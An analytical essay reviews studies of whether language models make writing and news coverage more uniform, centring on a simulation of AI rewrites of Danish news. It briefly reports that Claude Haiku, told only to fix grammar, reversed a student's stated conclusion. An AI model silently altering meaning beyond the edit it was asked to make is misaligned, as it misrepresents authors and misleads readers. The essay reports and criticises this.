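If each model wrote in its own way, newsrooms could restore variety by using different models. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models, and based their main comparison on seven models from different companies. The tasks were to list unusual uses for an everyday object, write a chain of words in which each suggests the next, and name ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

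The models' answers were individually about as original as people's, but they resembled one another much more. For the unusual uses, the average distance (1 minus cosine similarity) was 0.46 between two models' answers, compared with 0.74 between two people's. The distances were 0.53 and 0.84 for the word chains, and 0.67 and 0.82 for the unrelated words.

Part of the gap between models and people came from the format of their answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers to the first test, the distances were 0.71 for models and 0.85 for people, a gap about half the original size. Using models from different companies made little difference. Their average distance was 0.445, compared with 0.441 for five Llama models. The journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), reaches the same overall conclusion.

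In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. In 79 per cent of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity to one another above 0.8. For pairs of different models, the average similarity between their answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave identical answers.

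Whether those similarities are high depends on the baseline. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues offer this range only as a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a better baseline in the same data by pairing answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they identified the ideas, and between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.8.

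Much of the apparent convergence therefore arises because the two texts answer the same question, but some remains. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61 per cent of the pairs of responses to the same request in Jiang and colleagues' study had a similarity score above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

Neither study has a human comparison group, which is a serious gap. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so without human answers we can't tell whether a model that does so 80 or 90 per cent of the time is more predictable than they are. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

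#### Similar points in different words

Embeddings may also make models' answers look more alike than readers would find them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with these ratings. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.61. Embedding similarity did not correlate significantly with ratings of similarity in form.

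Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 measures. For each measure, they calculated

(D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

where the three distances are those between random pairs of answers, between different models' answers to the same request, and between one model's own answers to it. A score of 1 means that another model's answer is as close as a second answer from the same model, and 0 means that it is as far away as a random one. For embeddings, the score was (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91. For BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, it was only 0.34. The models made similar points in different words.

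Whether models are growing more alike over time may depend partly on what is measured. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) found that models' answers to open-ended prompts had grown more alike since 2023. Qiu and colleagues compared releases from five model families between 2024 and 2026 and also found convergence in overall meaning. On most of the other measures that changed significantly, however, individual models became more repetitive but less like one another. An outlet that uses a different model from its competitors may therefore get different style and wording, but not necessarily different content.

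### When people write with a model's help

In all of these studies, a model wrote the text. Many journalists instead use models for ideas or edits, and the effects of this seem smaller. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, people who had help from GPT-4 wrote stories that were more creative, but also more alike, than those of people working alone.

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. In the conference paper *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), they report an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations towards greater similarity. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random result from the AI group would be more homogeneous than one from the other group about 59 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent if AI made no difference. Wenger and Kenett tested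 models answering alone and found much larger differences, between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations, though the tasks and measures differ too much for an exact comparison.

The effect was stronger when the task restricted what people could write about, as news usually does. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* reports that the real-world studies in the analysis also showed a small but significant fall in the diversity of ideas.

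How much texts written with a model resemble one another depends greatly on how people use it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave a random 55 access to GPT-4o mini. About half of those 55 used it only for information or advice, or not at all. Their essays were spread out on a map of the embeddings much like those of people without access. The heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster away from everyone else's, and the share that stayed neutral on the question was 69 per cent higher than among people without access. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

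The experiment randomised only access to the model, and people chose how much to rely on it. Heavy use may therefore not have caused the neutrality, since people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write.

A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, along with an expert's comments and the students' own revisions. They gave the same drafts and comments to three models. The students made small changes that moved their essays in various directions in embedding space. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, and moved the essays into a region that had contained no human-written ones. They did this even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and Claude Haiku's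 "grammar" edit changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

An edit like that would be a serious error in a newspaper, regardless of its effect on diversity. But edits that move essays in the same direction do not necessarily make them more alike. If every essay moved equally far, the distances between them would stay the same. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the edited essays were less diverse, but they rely mainly on two-dimensional maps, which can leave out most of the variation. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, such maps captured only 25 to 41 per cent of it.

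### Is it fair to compare one model with many people?

Fifty answers from one model to the same prompt differ only through the random choice of words, whereas fifty people would each draw on different experiences. Prompting the model repeatedly is more like asking one person the same question fifty times and erasing their memory after each answer, so repetitive answers would not be surprising.

A fair comparison of model and human texts depends on the situation it is meant to represent. If twenty newsrooms paste the same press release into the same chatbot with nearly the same instructions, twenty samples from one model closely match what readers would get. If each newsroom supplies its own interviews and documents, a fair test has to give the model different material for each sample.

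Kim and colleagues came close to such a test by giving the models a sketch of each human writer, with that person's main argument, background and tone. When one model wrote on behalf of different people who shared a main argument, on average 18.4 per cent of its supporting arguments were unique. That was twice the rate without a sketch, but less than half the human rate. Such a sketch contains much less than the person knows, and a reporter's notes would give a model more to work with.

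General instructions to be original have more limited effects. The strongest one that Wenger and Kenett tried, which included the promise of a $200 reward, raised the average distance between models' lists of unusual uses from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the human average of 0.74. Even an instruction to be bland and unoriginal raised it, to 0.49. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request for a metaphor in five ways, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. This made the answers more diverse in embedding space, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that was not statistically significant.

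The most favorable result for varied instructions comes from *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* (2026). A model wrote 300 story plots in the roles of ten different characters, and people then wrote stories with or without seeing some of the plots. The stories by people who saw plots were as diverse as those by people who saw none, and perhaps more diverse when people saw only one plot. Because people wrote the final stories, the study shows that a model can supply ideas without making human work more uniform, but not that the model's own stories would vary as much.

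The choice of human texts for comparison matters just as much for news. Essayists and storytellers usually try to write something original, so a model's texts could be less varied than theirs and still more varied than the articles of outlets that reprint the same agency copy.

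## What happens to a country's news when AI rewrites replace part of it?

Johansen and Baumann had language models rewrite part of a year of Danish news. The latest version of their study, from 30 November 2026, is retitled *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*. When each rewrite was based on one article, coverage of the same event became more varied in Denmark's actual news supply, where agency copy is common. Without the agency copy, coverage became more uniform, but this result depends heavily on events that only two or three articles covered.

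### How the simulation works

The articles come from Infomedia, a company that archives almost everything 362 Danish outlets publish online. Only one media company refused to take part. Software grouped each day's articles into topics, each meant to be a single event, such as one football match. Johansen and Baumann dropped very short articles, the longest 10% of articles, and any that did not fit into a group of at least five. This left the 104,761 articles and 9,267 topics that make up the homogeneous environment.

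To check how well articles had been grouped by topic, the researchers compared pairs of articles from different outlets. Within a topic, 81 per cent of pairs shared at least two named entities, against 3 per cent of pairs from different topics on the same day. The within-topic figure was only 68 per cent in the heterogeneous environment, so some of its extra variety may come from articles about slightly different events.

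The newspaper *Lolland-Falsters Folketidende* illustrates the homogeneous environment. Its editor recalls in the Constructive Institute's *We still dont really know what to do* (2026) that in late 2022 the paper's website consisted mainly of Ritzau stories and photos left over from the print edition.

Suppose a topic has twelve articles and the AI share is 25 per cent. The program removes three articles at random. For each one, it picks another article on the topic at random and asks a model to rewrite it in the style of the outlet whose article was removed. If a tabloid loses its report on a strike, it might receive a tabloid version of a broadcaster's report. In multi-source rewriting, the model combines two articles. The program never gives the model the removed article, so each replacement removes one human report and adds a new version of another.

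Under the standard prompt, each model had to write a "verbose, restructured, and expansive" version in the usual style of a named news website, with the same word count as the original. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-4-Scout each produced rewrites for AI shares of 10, 25 and 50 per cent, from one or two sources, in both environments. These combinations made 36 conditions, and another 12 used a random mixture of the three models. Johansen and Baumann ran each condition once, so their confidence intervals reflect differences between topics but not chance differences in which articles the program selected.

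### Similarity fell in one environment and rose in the other

The table shows the change in mean within-topic similarity, which started at 0.838 in the homogeneous environment and 0.762 in the heterogeneous one. Negative numbers mean that coverage became more varied.

| Environment | Sources per rewrite | AI share | GPT-4o | Llama-4-Scout | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | One | 10% | −0.007 | −0.007 | −0.012 |
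| Homogeneous | One | 50% | −0.018 | −0.016 | −0.029 |
| Homogeneous | Two | 10% | −0.005 | 0.000 | −0.008 |
| Homogeneous | Two | 50% | −0.004 | +0.010 | −0.003 |
| Heterogeneous | One | 10% | +0.035 | +0.034 | +0.027 |
| Heterogeneous | One | 50% | +0.044 | +0.044 | +0.030 |
| Heterogeneous | Two | 10% | −0.001 | +0.004 | −0.002 |
| Heterogeneous | Two | 50% | +0.010 | +0.021 | +0.011 |

Single-source rewriting lowered similarity in every homogeneous condition and raised it in every heterogeneous one, by 0.019 to 0.044. Multi-source rewriting made a clear difference only once it replaced half the articles, and only in the heterogeneous environment. Mixing the three models gave the same pattern as using one.

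When single-source rewrites made up 50 per cent of the articles, DeepSeek's moved the homogeneous environment more than a third of the way towards the heterogeneous one, while GPT-4o's moved the heterogeneous environment more than halfway towards the homogeneous one.

Most of the fall in similarity in the homogeneous environment came from events that outlets had covered mainly through agency copy. On those topics, similarity fell by 0.023 to 0.039, depending on the model, when single-source rewrites made up 50 per cent of the news. On topics found in both environments, the same share of rewrites lowered similarity in the homogeneous environment by only 0.010 to 0.021.

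This smaller effect is also less certain. Johansen and Baumann repeated their analysis with two other embedding models, BGE-M3 and Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which read each article in one pass instead of in pieces. The main results held, but under BGE-M3 the fall on the shared topics shrank to 0.002 for GPT-4o and 0.001 for Llama, both close to zero. The evidence that rewriting makes coverage more varied in embedding space is good for agency-dominated coverage but weaker for events that outlets also covered independently.

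### Copying and averaging

Replacing articles with versions of other articles could change similarity even if the AI rewriting had no effect of its own. Johansen and Baumann therefore ran two controls without AI, using the same removed articles and sources as the DeepSeek simulations.

In the first control, the outlet publishes a copy of the source. The copy is as similar to each of the other articles as the source is, and its similarity to the source itself is 1, so copying tends to make coverage more uniform. In the homogeneous environment, copying raised mean similarity from 0.838 to as much as 0.856, while DeepSeek's rewrites of the same sources lowered it to 0.809. Everything else was the same, so the difference of 0.047 must come from the model's changes to the text.

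The second control replaces each removed article with the average of two source embeddings, rescaled to length 1. This raised similarity further, to as much as 0.893, for a geometrical reason. If two embeddings of length 1 have a similarity of s, their average has a length of √((1 + s)/2), which is less than 1 because they point in slightly different directions. Rescaling makes up for the lost length. If both sources also have a similarity of s to some third article, the average's similarity to that article is

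s / √((1 + s)/2)

With s = 0.838, this is about 0.874, so the average is closer to the third article than either source is. Two averages made from separate pairs of sources are even closer to each other, at 0.838/0.919, or about 0.912.

Replacing half the articles with DeepSeek's multi-source rewrites left mean similarity at 0.835, so a model that combines two reports does more than produce their midpoint. It seems to pull the sources together somewhat while also adding differences of its own, and in the homogeneous environment the two effects nearly cancel.

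### Events that few outlets covered

In the heterogeneous environment, replacing a tenth of the articles with GPT-4o's single-source rewrites raised similarity by 0.035, and replacing half raised it by only 0.044. In the homogeneous environment, the effect nearly tripled when the share replaced rose from a tenth to half.

The likely reason is that the simulation gives every topic with an available source at least one rewrite, however low the AI share. Removing agency copy left some topics in the heterogeneous environment with only two articles. In such a topic, the program replaces one article with the model's rewrite of the other, whether the intended AI share is 10 per cent or 50. The topic then consists of an article and its rewrite, which for GPT-4o have an average similarity of about 0.91.

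This effect is very small in larger topics. A topic with twelve articles has 66 pairs, and only one of them joins a given rewrite to its source. But the overall figure weights small and large topics equally.

Johansen and Baumann's breakdown supports this explanation. When GPT-4o rewrites made up 10 per cent of articles, their closeness to their sources raised mean similarity by 0.042 in the heterogeneous environment, while all other factors together lowered it by 0.007. In the homogeneous environment, this closeness raised mean similarity by less than 0.002. Multi-source rewriting, which skips topics with fewer than four articles, had almost no effect at the same 10 per cent share.

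The result would probably change sign if every pair of articles counted equally instead of every topic. The study reports average similarities for each type of pair, and the number of pairs can be estimated from the sizes of the topics. For GPT-4o at a 50 per cent share, a rough calculation gives a fall in the heterogeneous environment from 0.741 to about 0.725. The same calculation for the homogeneous environment gives a fall of about the same size. (These averages start lower than 0.762 because large topics, which have most of the pairs, were more varied.)

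Counting topics equally is still a reasonable choice. If two newspapers send reporters to a council meeting and one then switches to rewriting the other's report, the public loses half of the independent coverage of that meeting. The loss is this large because so few outlets were there, regardless of how similar their reports were. The contrast between the environments therefore partly reflects the number of reports per event. Johansen and Baumann acknowledge that removing agency copy reduced both the number of articles per topic and their similarity, and they do not present the comparison as a controlled test of similarity alone.

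### Uniform topics, varied topics and politics

Comparing topics within one environment gives better evidence that initial similarity matters. For each topic, Johansen and Baumann calculated the average similarity of the AI-written articles to the rest of the coverage, then subtracted the same average for the remaining human articles. A negative result means the rewrites stand out more than the human articles. The researchers then ranked the topics by how similar the original human articles were to one another.

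In all 36 conditions, the result was lower for the most uniform third of topics than for the most varied third. Even a modest rewrite is an outlier when ten outlets have run the same Ritzau report, but it is no more unusual than the others when each outlet has written its own.

This pattern could have been a statistical artifact, because some topics rank as very uniform partly by chance, when a few of their articles happen to be near-copies. If the same articles are used both to rank the topic and to judge the rewrites, the rewrites will look unusual by comparison. To rule this out, Johansen and Baumann randomly split each topic's human articles into two halves, using one to rank the topics and the other to make the comparison. The difference between the two thirds kept its direction in all 36 conditions, and the confidence intervals for the two thirds did not overlap in 35 of them.

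When an AI rewrite combines two articles, the result tends to be further from the rest of the coverage if the sources are nearly identical, and closer to it if they are very different.

This might matter for political news, for example. By convention, Danish parties belong to either a left-leaning red bloc, which includes the Social Democrats, or a right-leaning blue bloc, which includes Venstre and the Conservatives. Johansen and Baumann searched each article for the names of parties and politicians. They classified a political topic as one-bloc if at least 80 per cent of the articles that named a bloc named the same one, and as both-bloc otherwise.

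In the heterogeneous environment, multi-source rewriting at a 50 per cent share raised similarity more on both-bloc topics than on one-bloc topics. With stricter cut-offs of 90 and 100 per cent, the difference was 0.025 to 0.030. The difference also appeared with all three language models under the two other embedding models. Combining sources therefore made coverage more alike most strongly on topics involving politicians from both sides, where readers may most want to see different accounts.

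The cause seems to be mostly the distance between the sources. Two randomly chosen articles were on average 0.237 apart on a both-bloc topic and 0.189 apart on a one-bloc topic. When Johansen and Baumann allowed for this, most of the difference in how far the merged articles moved towards the rest of the coverage disappeared. In the homogeneous environment, the distances were almost equal, at 0.176 and 0.174, presumably because outlets were using the same agency reports.

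The models usually did this without dropping one side. In 238 cases, one source named only red-bloc politicians and the other named only blue-bloc ones. The combined article named both blocs in 83 per cent of these cases. However, naming a politician is much easier than preserving what the politician argued, and the study did not measure whether the arguments were preserved. The political results also rest on few topics, 159 both-bloc and 294 one-bloc in the heterogeneous environment.

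### A narrower spread, even where similarity falls

The dispersion of similarity followed a different pattern from the mean. Under multi-source rewriting, it was lower for AI-written articles than for human ones in all 18 conditions, by roughly 0.01 to 0.02 compared with a human level of about 0.10. Single-source rewriting produced no consistent difference. DeepSeek's single-source rewrites had slightly lower dispersion than human articles, while GPT-4o's and Llama's had about the same dispersion in the homogeneous environment and slightly more in the heterogeneous one.

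This fits how the rewrites were made. A single-source rewrite is very similar to one article on its topic, its source, and less similar to everything else, so its similarities vary widely. An article that combines two sources is fairly similar to both but has no near-duplicate, so its similarities vary less.

The rewrites also varied less in features that software can measure. Johansen and Baumann calculated each feature's standard deviation within topics and expressed the differences relative to how much these standard deviations normally vary. On this scale, the spread in named entities was 1.1 to 1.4 lower for AI-written articles. The spread in length was 1.1 lower with GPT-4o, 0.9 with Llama and only 0.3 with DeepSeek. With every model, the spread in figures was about 0.8 lower and the spread in tone about 0.3 lower.

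So in the homogeneous environment, articles could move further apart in embedding space while becoming more alike in length and in the number of people and places they named.

Two features of the comparison probably exaggerate the narrowing. The AI-written articles all came from one model with one prompt, while the human articles came from many newsrooms with their own rules about length. Johansen and Baumann make a similar point about standardised production. The groups of AI-written articles were also often small, especially at low AI shares, and small samples tend to understate spread. For two articles drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, the sample standard deviation averages only about 80 per cent of the true one.

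### Does the prompt matter?

The standard prompt asks for variety by telling the model to restructure and expand the text and to write in the outlet's own style, so Johansen and Baumann had DeepSeek repeat the simulation with six other prompts. Three left out the outlet's name, the request to differentiate the article, or both. The other three asked for minimal editing for a cost-conscious local outlet, a neutral, news-agency-style summary of about 200 words, and a rewrite that preserved every named source, figure and factual claim.

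With a single source, the direction of the effect hardly depended on the instructions. Similarity fell in the homogeneous environment and rose in the heterogeneous one even when the prompt didn't ask for a distinctive article. Leaving out the outlet's name moved the rewrites further from both their sources and the surrounding coverage, but only when the prompt asked for a distinctive article. In that case, the name seems to limit how far a rewrite moves.

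Minimal editing was the exception, changing mean similarity by only 0.001 when half the articles in the homogeneous environment were replaced. With the two other embedding models, similarity rose by 0.004 and 0.007. This fits an instruction that comes close to copying, but plain copying raised similarity by 0.018, so even DeepSeek's light edits must have altered the text noticeably. A newsroom that uses AI only to tidy up agency copy would add almost no variety and might slightly reduce it.

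The effect of the agency-style summary is harder to judge because it depends on the embedding model. On the main measure, summaries of two sources lowered similarity by 0.026 in the homogeneous environment and by 0.010 in the heterogeneous one. With the two other embedding models, the first change was about zero and the second was an increase of 0.014 or 0.017. Results differed less between models for all other instructions. The discrepancy may arise because the main measure averages the embeddings of consecutive pieces of an article, and averaging tends to bring texts closer together, as in the second control. A 200-word summary has fewer pieces to average than a full article, so it could look more distinctive than it is.

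With two sources, the instructions mattered more. Some raised similarity and others lowered it in both environments. But with a 50 per cent share of AI rewrites in the heterogeneous environment, every instruction except the agency-style summary raised it.

Other settings changed the size of the effect. GPT-4o produced the same overall pattern when told to plan its rewrite before writing. Higher temperatures made similarity fall further in the homogeneous environment, where the fall reached 0.104 at a temperature of 1.2 and a 50 per cent share. With the other embedding models, that fall was only about half as large. High temperatures also make unsuitable words more likely, so some of the added variety may not be useful.

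Using several models did not reliably widen the spread of coverage either. Similarity was more dispersed with the mixture of models than with GPT-4o alone in 5 of 12 conditions and less dispersed in 2. Compared with DeepSeek alone, it was more dispersed in 2 and less dispersed in 7. This fits Wenger and Kenett's finding that models from different companies gave answers to creative tasks that were about as similar as those from models in one family.

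### How far the results carry over to real newsrooms

The simulation randomly selects which articles to remove and which sources to rewrite, but newsrooms don't make either choice at random. An editor would probably use AI first for stories the newsroom would otherwise have taken from an agency, and last for its own investigations. Because the simulation is as likely to remove an exclusive as a reprint, it probably overstates the loss of independent reporting.

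The random choice of source is likely to have the opposite bias, because real copying starts from a few prominent places. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) examined 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9 per cent had a near-copy at another outlet. The earliest version was most often on the website of an agency such as Reuters or an agency's client. Rewrites of the same source were very alike in the Danish data, so if twenty newsrooms all have a model rewrite the same Reuters report, their articles will be closer together than if each had picked a source at random.

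The simulation also replaces articles and never adds any. Johansen and Baumann chose this to keep a larger volume of news from confusing the results, and because newsrooms have limited budgets. But AI can also make new outlets possible, such as Projekt Y, which launched in Denmark on 27 October 2026. Its editors choose the stories and angles, AI drafts the articles, and the editors check and sometimes rewrite them, according to B.T.'s *Dansk medie med nyheder skrevet af kunstig intelligens lanceres tirsdag* (2026).

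The difference between replacing an article and adding one is largest for events with little coverage. Suppose two articles on an event have a similarity of 0.70. If a rewrite of the first replaces the second, the remaining pair has a similarity of about 0.91. If a third outlet publishes the rewrite instead, the three pairs have similarities of perhaps 0.70, 0.91 and 0.67, which average 0.76. Coverage looks somewhat more uniform, but both original articles remain available.

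Projekt Y also publishes short bulleted articles, which the standard prompt does not cover. Its first day included some of little more than 100 words, according to Politiken's *Chef for nyt dansk ai-medie* (2026). The closest match in the simulation is the agency-style summary, where the embedding models' results differ most.

Denmark is one small country with a dominant national news agency, and its state spends €51 million a year on subsidies for commercial news media, according to the Reuters Institute. French outlets also rely heavily on shared text, as Cagé and colleagues showed. But the same share of AI rewrites could have a different effect elsewhere, because the results depend heavily on how many outlets cover an event and how much of their text comes from an agency.

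The age of the models is another source of doubt. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newsrooms can now use far more capable systems, though these may write with more skill but no more variety. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini rewrote personal narratives, and all three moved the texts towards a similar style. Matching each rewrite to its source by the words it used succeeded for 15.7 per cent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 2.3 per cent of Claude's and 0.3 per cent of Gemini's. Personal stories have more individual style to lose than news reports do, and the test measured only style, whereas the Danish embeddings combine style with content. Still, the large differences between current models suggest that a newsroom's choice of model could matter more than it did among the three in the Danish simulation.

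The heterogeneous environment has a weakness of its own in how Johansen and Baumann identified agency copy. They removed every article whose text had a similarity of at least 0.65 to a Ritzau report from the same day or an adjacent day. That threshold looks low, since the remaining articles on a topic had an average similarity of 0.762 to one another. If the same embeddings underlie both figures, the filter must also have removed many independent reports on events that Ritzau covered. The article counts also suggest this. The filter removed all but about 1,100 of some 40,800 articles in the 3,929 topics that dropped out, compared with just over a fifth of the articles in the topics that remained. The heterogeneous environment may therefore show what Danish outlets cover when Ritzau does not, more than how they would cover the same events without it.

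## What is the "gravity well", and do the data fit it?

Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *Autonomous AI imitators increase diversity in homogeneous information ecosystems*, use the metaphor of a gravity well to explain why AI rewriting had opposite effects in their two Danish environments. A star bends the space around it, so passing objects fall towards it. In the metaphor, a language model's articles similarly drift towards the region of embedding space that is most probable under the model.

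### How the metaphor changed

In the March 2025 version, human-written articles are scattered in embedding space because outlets differ. When AI rewrites replace some of these articles, the rewrites are closer together, so coverage becomes less varied.

It is harder to explain why uniform coverage spreads out, because a well should not push articles apart. The March text acknowledged that the metaphor "shifts slightly" here. The articles start so close together that small random variations in the model's wording are enough to spread them out. This is a second mechanism, because random variation would spread out near-identical articles with or without a well.

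The fourth version, from early 2026, used a single mechanism for both cases by placing the well at the model's typical article on a subject. If every outlet runs the same Ritzau report on a strike, the articles lie at almost the same point, and the model's typical strike article probably lies some distance away. Each rewrite therefore leaves the cluster, and coverage widens. If the outlets had written their own reports, their articles would lie all around the model's typical one, and rewriting would pull them closer together.

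The version of 30 November 2026 no longer uses the term "gravity well". Johansen and Baumann instead compare different types of article pairs and measure how far each rewrite moves relative to its source. The metaphor is still worth testing because it leads to predictions about AI shares above 50 per cent, the highest share in their main simulation.

Some of the March claims have not held up, including the claim that the pull grows stronger as more AI-written articles enter the news. In the simulation, a model's rewrite of a given article is the same text whatever the share of AI-written articles, so raising that share moves more articles but does not move any of them further.

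The March version also placed multi-source rewrites outside the well's main pull, because they made even the heterogeneous environment more varied. In the November results, these rewrites made that environment more uniform at a 50 per cent share with all three models. Either of two changes to the measure could have reversed the result. The embedding model reads only 128 tokens at a time, and the earlier versions do not mention cutting articles into windows, so they probably compared little more than the opening paragraphs. They also averaged over articles instead of topics.

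A third piece of evidence was that AI-written articles had a narrower range of similarity scores than human-written ones, but a narrow range does not mean that the articles lie close together.

### The metaphor as a formula

Treat the articles on one topic as points, and measure their spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from their centre. Let p be the AI share, V_H the variance of the human articles, V_A the variance of the AI-written ones, and d the distance between the centres of the two groups. Then

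total variance = (1 − p)V_H + pV_A + p(1 − p)d²

The centre of the mixed collection lies on the line between the two groups' centres, pd from the human one and (1 − p)d from the AI one. Measuring a group's spread from this centre instead of its own adds the square of the distance between them. The human articles therefore contribute (1 − p)(V_H + p²d²) to the collection's spread, and the AI-written ones contribute p(V_A + (1 − p)²d²). The two terms with d² add up to p(1 − p)d².

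The first two terms describe the variation within each group. The third is the extra spread from the two groups being in different places. It is zero when one group is absent and largest when the groups are equal in size.

Suppose the human articles have a variance of 1, the AI-written ones have a variance of 0.6, and d² is 1. As the AI share grows, total variance peaks at 1.09 at 30 per cent, returns to 1 at 60 per cent and ends at 0.6 at 100 per cent. If the human articles start with a variance of 2 and nothing else changes, total variance falls from the first rewrite. So one cluster of AI-written articles can widen uniform coverage and compress varied coverage, as the metaphor requires.

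In general, the first few rewrites add variety if d² is greater than V_H − V_A. When the AI-written articles are the less varied group, total variance is back where it started at an AI share of

p = 1 − (V_H − V_A)/d²

and is below the starting level at any higher share.

This makes the fourth version's rule about location more precise. Whether the well lies "inside" or "beside" human coverage does not by itself determine whether rewrites add variety. For example, with variances of 1 and 0.6 and d² of 0.5, the AI centre is closer to the human centre than a typical human article is, yet the first rewrites still add a little variety.

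The formula also shows that if model-written articles vary less than human ones, any gain in variety from a well is temporary. Once the AI share is high enough, coverage must end up less varied than it was, even where it started out uniform. This never happens if model-written articles vary as much as human ones, so the size of V_A is crucial.

### Testing it on pairs of articles

The formula translates easily into cosine similarities. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between two articles is 2 minus twice their similarity, and the variance of a large group is half the average squared distance between its members. The variance is therefore 1 minus the average similarity. If HH, AA and AH are the average similarities of human–human, AI–AI and AI–human pairs, the formula becomes

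mean similarity = (1 − p)² × HH + 2p(1 − p) × AH + p² × AA

and d² is HH + AA − 2AH. The first few rewrites lower mean similarity whenever AH is less than HH, which is to say whenever rewrites are less like human articles than human articles are like one another.

Johansen and Baumann report these averages. The table gives them for GPT-4o when it rewrites half of the articles.

| Environment | Sources per rewrite | Human–human | AI–other human | AI–AI, all pairs | AI–AI, same source | AI–own source |
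|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | One | 0.769 | 0.731 | 0.766 | 0.930 | 0.914 |
| Homogeneous | Two | 0.769 | 0.735 | 0.830 | 0.878 | 0.847 |
| Heterogeneous | One | 0.736 | 0.695 | 0.737 | 0.926 | 0.909 |
| Heterogeneous | Two | 0.733 | 0.696 | 0.804 | 0.866 | 0.831 |

At a 50 per cent AI share, a quarter of article pairs are human–human, a quarter are AI–AI and half are mixed, excluding pairs that join a rewrite to its own source. With single-source rewriting in the homogeneous environment, the mean similarity of these pairs is about 0.749, compared with 0.769 for the human articles, so coverage has become more varied.

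That agrees with the metaphor, but the AI–AI column does not. The rewrites have an average similarity to one another of 0.766, almost the same as that among the human articles. In the formula, V_A is 0.234 and V_H is 0.231. The rewrites lie to one side of the human articles, with a d² of 0.073, but are no closer together than the human articles are. The spread is also about the same in the heterogeneous environment, where the two figures are 0.737 and 0.736. If these averages stayed the same at higher AI shares, coverage in the homogeneous environment would never become less varied than it was at the start.

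Multi-source rewriting looks much more like a well. The merged articles have an average similarity of 0.830 to one another, compared with 0.769 for the human articles, and d² is 0.129. As the AI share rises, mean similarity falls from 0.769 to a low of about 0.760 at 26 per cent, then climbs to about 0.767 at 50 per cent and returns to 0.769 at about 53 per cent. Above that share, the mix is less varied than human articles alone, and adding more AI articles reduces variety further.

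By the same calculation, the crossover is at about 42 per cent for DeepSeek and 34 per cent for Llama. The simulation's results show a similar pattern. With Llama, similarity in the homogeneous environment was almost unchanged at a 10 per cent share, 0.005 higher at 25 per cent and 0.010 higher at 50 per cent. With DeepSeek, it was 0.010 lower at 25 per cent but only 0.003 lower at 50 per cent.

These crossovers are rough because they leave out a rewrite's similarity to its own source and are calculated with averages that stay fixed as the AI share changes. The AI–AI average for GPT-4o's merged articles actually rose from 0.782 at a 10 per cent AI share to 0.830 at 50 per cent, partly because more of them shared a source.

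The March version was therefore wrong to say that articles made from two sources escape the well, since they are the ones that cluster.

### An explanation without a well

A simpler account assumes only that each rewrite is a roughly fixed distance from its source. GPT-4o's single-source rewrites had an average similarity to the source of between 0.908 and 0.914 in both environments and at every AI share. DeepSeek's rewrites differed more from their sources, with averages between 0.877 and 0.887.

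If an event has two articles and GPT-4o's rewrite of one replaces the other, the similarity of the pair becomes about 0.91, whatever it was before. Near-copies that started at 0.98 have moved apart, while independent reports that started at 0.70 have moved together. AI rewriting therefore widens uniform coverage and narrows varied coverage, as in the Danish results, even though nothing pulls the articles towards a particular region of embedding space.

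With more articles, the outcome depends on how many there are. A rewrite forms one pair with its source, which is unusually similar, and one pair with each of the other articles, which are a little less similar than human pairs. In the heterogeneous environment, the source pair adds 0.909 − 0.736 = 0.173 to the topic's total, and each of the other pairs subtracts 0.736 − 0.695 = 0.041. One rewrite therefore raises mean similarity in topics of up to six articles and lowers it in larger ones. (These averages come mainly from large topics, so the threshold is only approximate.)

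The table alone therefore cannot reproduce the rise of 0.044 that Johansen and Baumann found in the heterogeneous environment when GPT-4o's single-source rewrites replaced half the articles. Large topics dominate the table, while the study's main measure counts every topic equally. One rewrite raises the value for a typical two-article topic by 0.173 and lowers it for a twelve-article topic by less than 0.004, so it would take about 48 twelve-article topics to offset one two-article topic.

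Johansen and Baumann's exact breakdown of the 0.044 shows the same thing. Pairs of a rewrite and its source contributed +0.057, and pairs of rewrites with the same source contributed +0.012. All other pairs lowered similarity, by 0.018 for a rewrite and another human article, 0.005 for rewrites with different sources, and 0.001 for two human articles.

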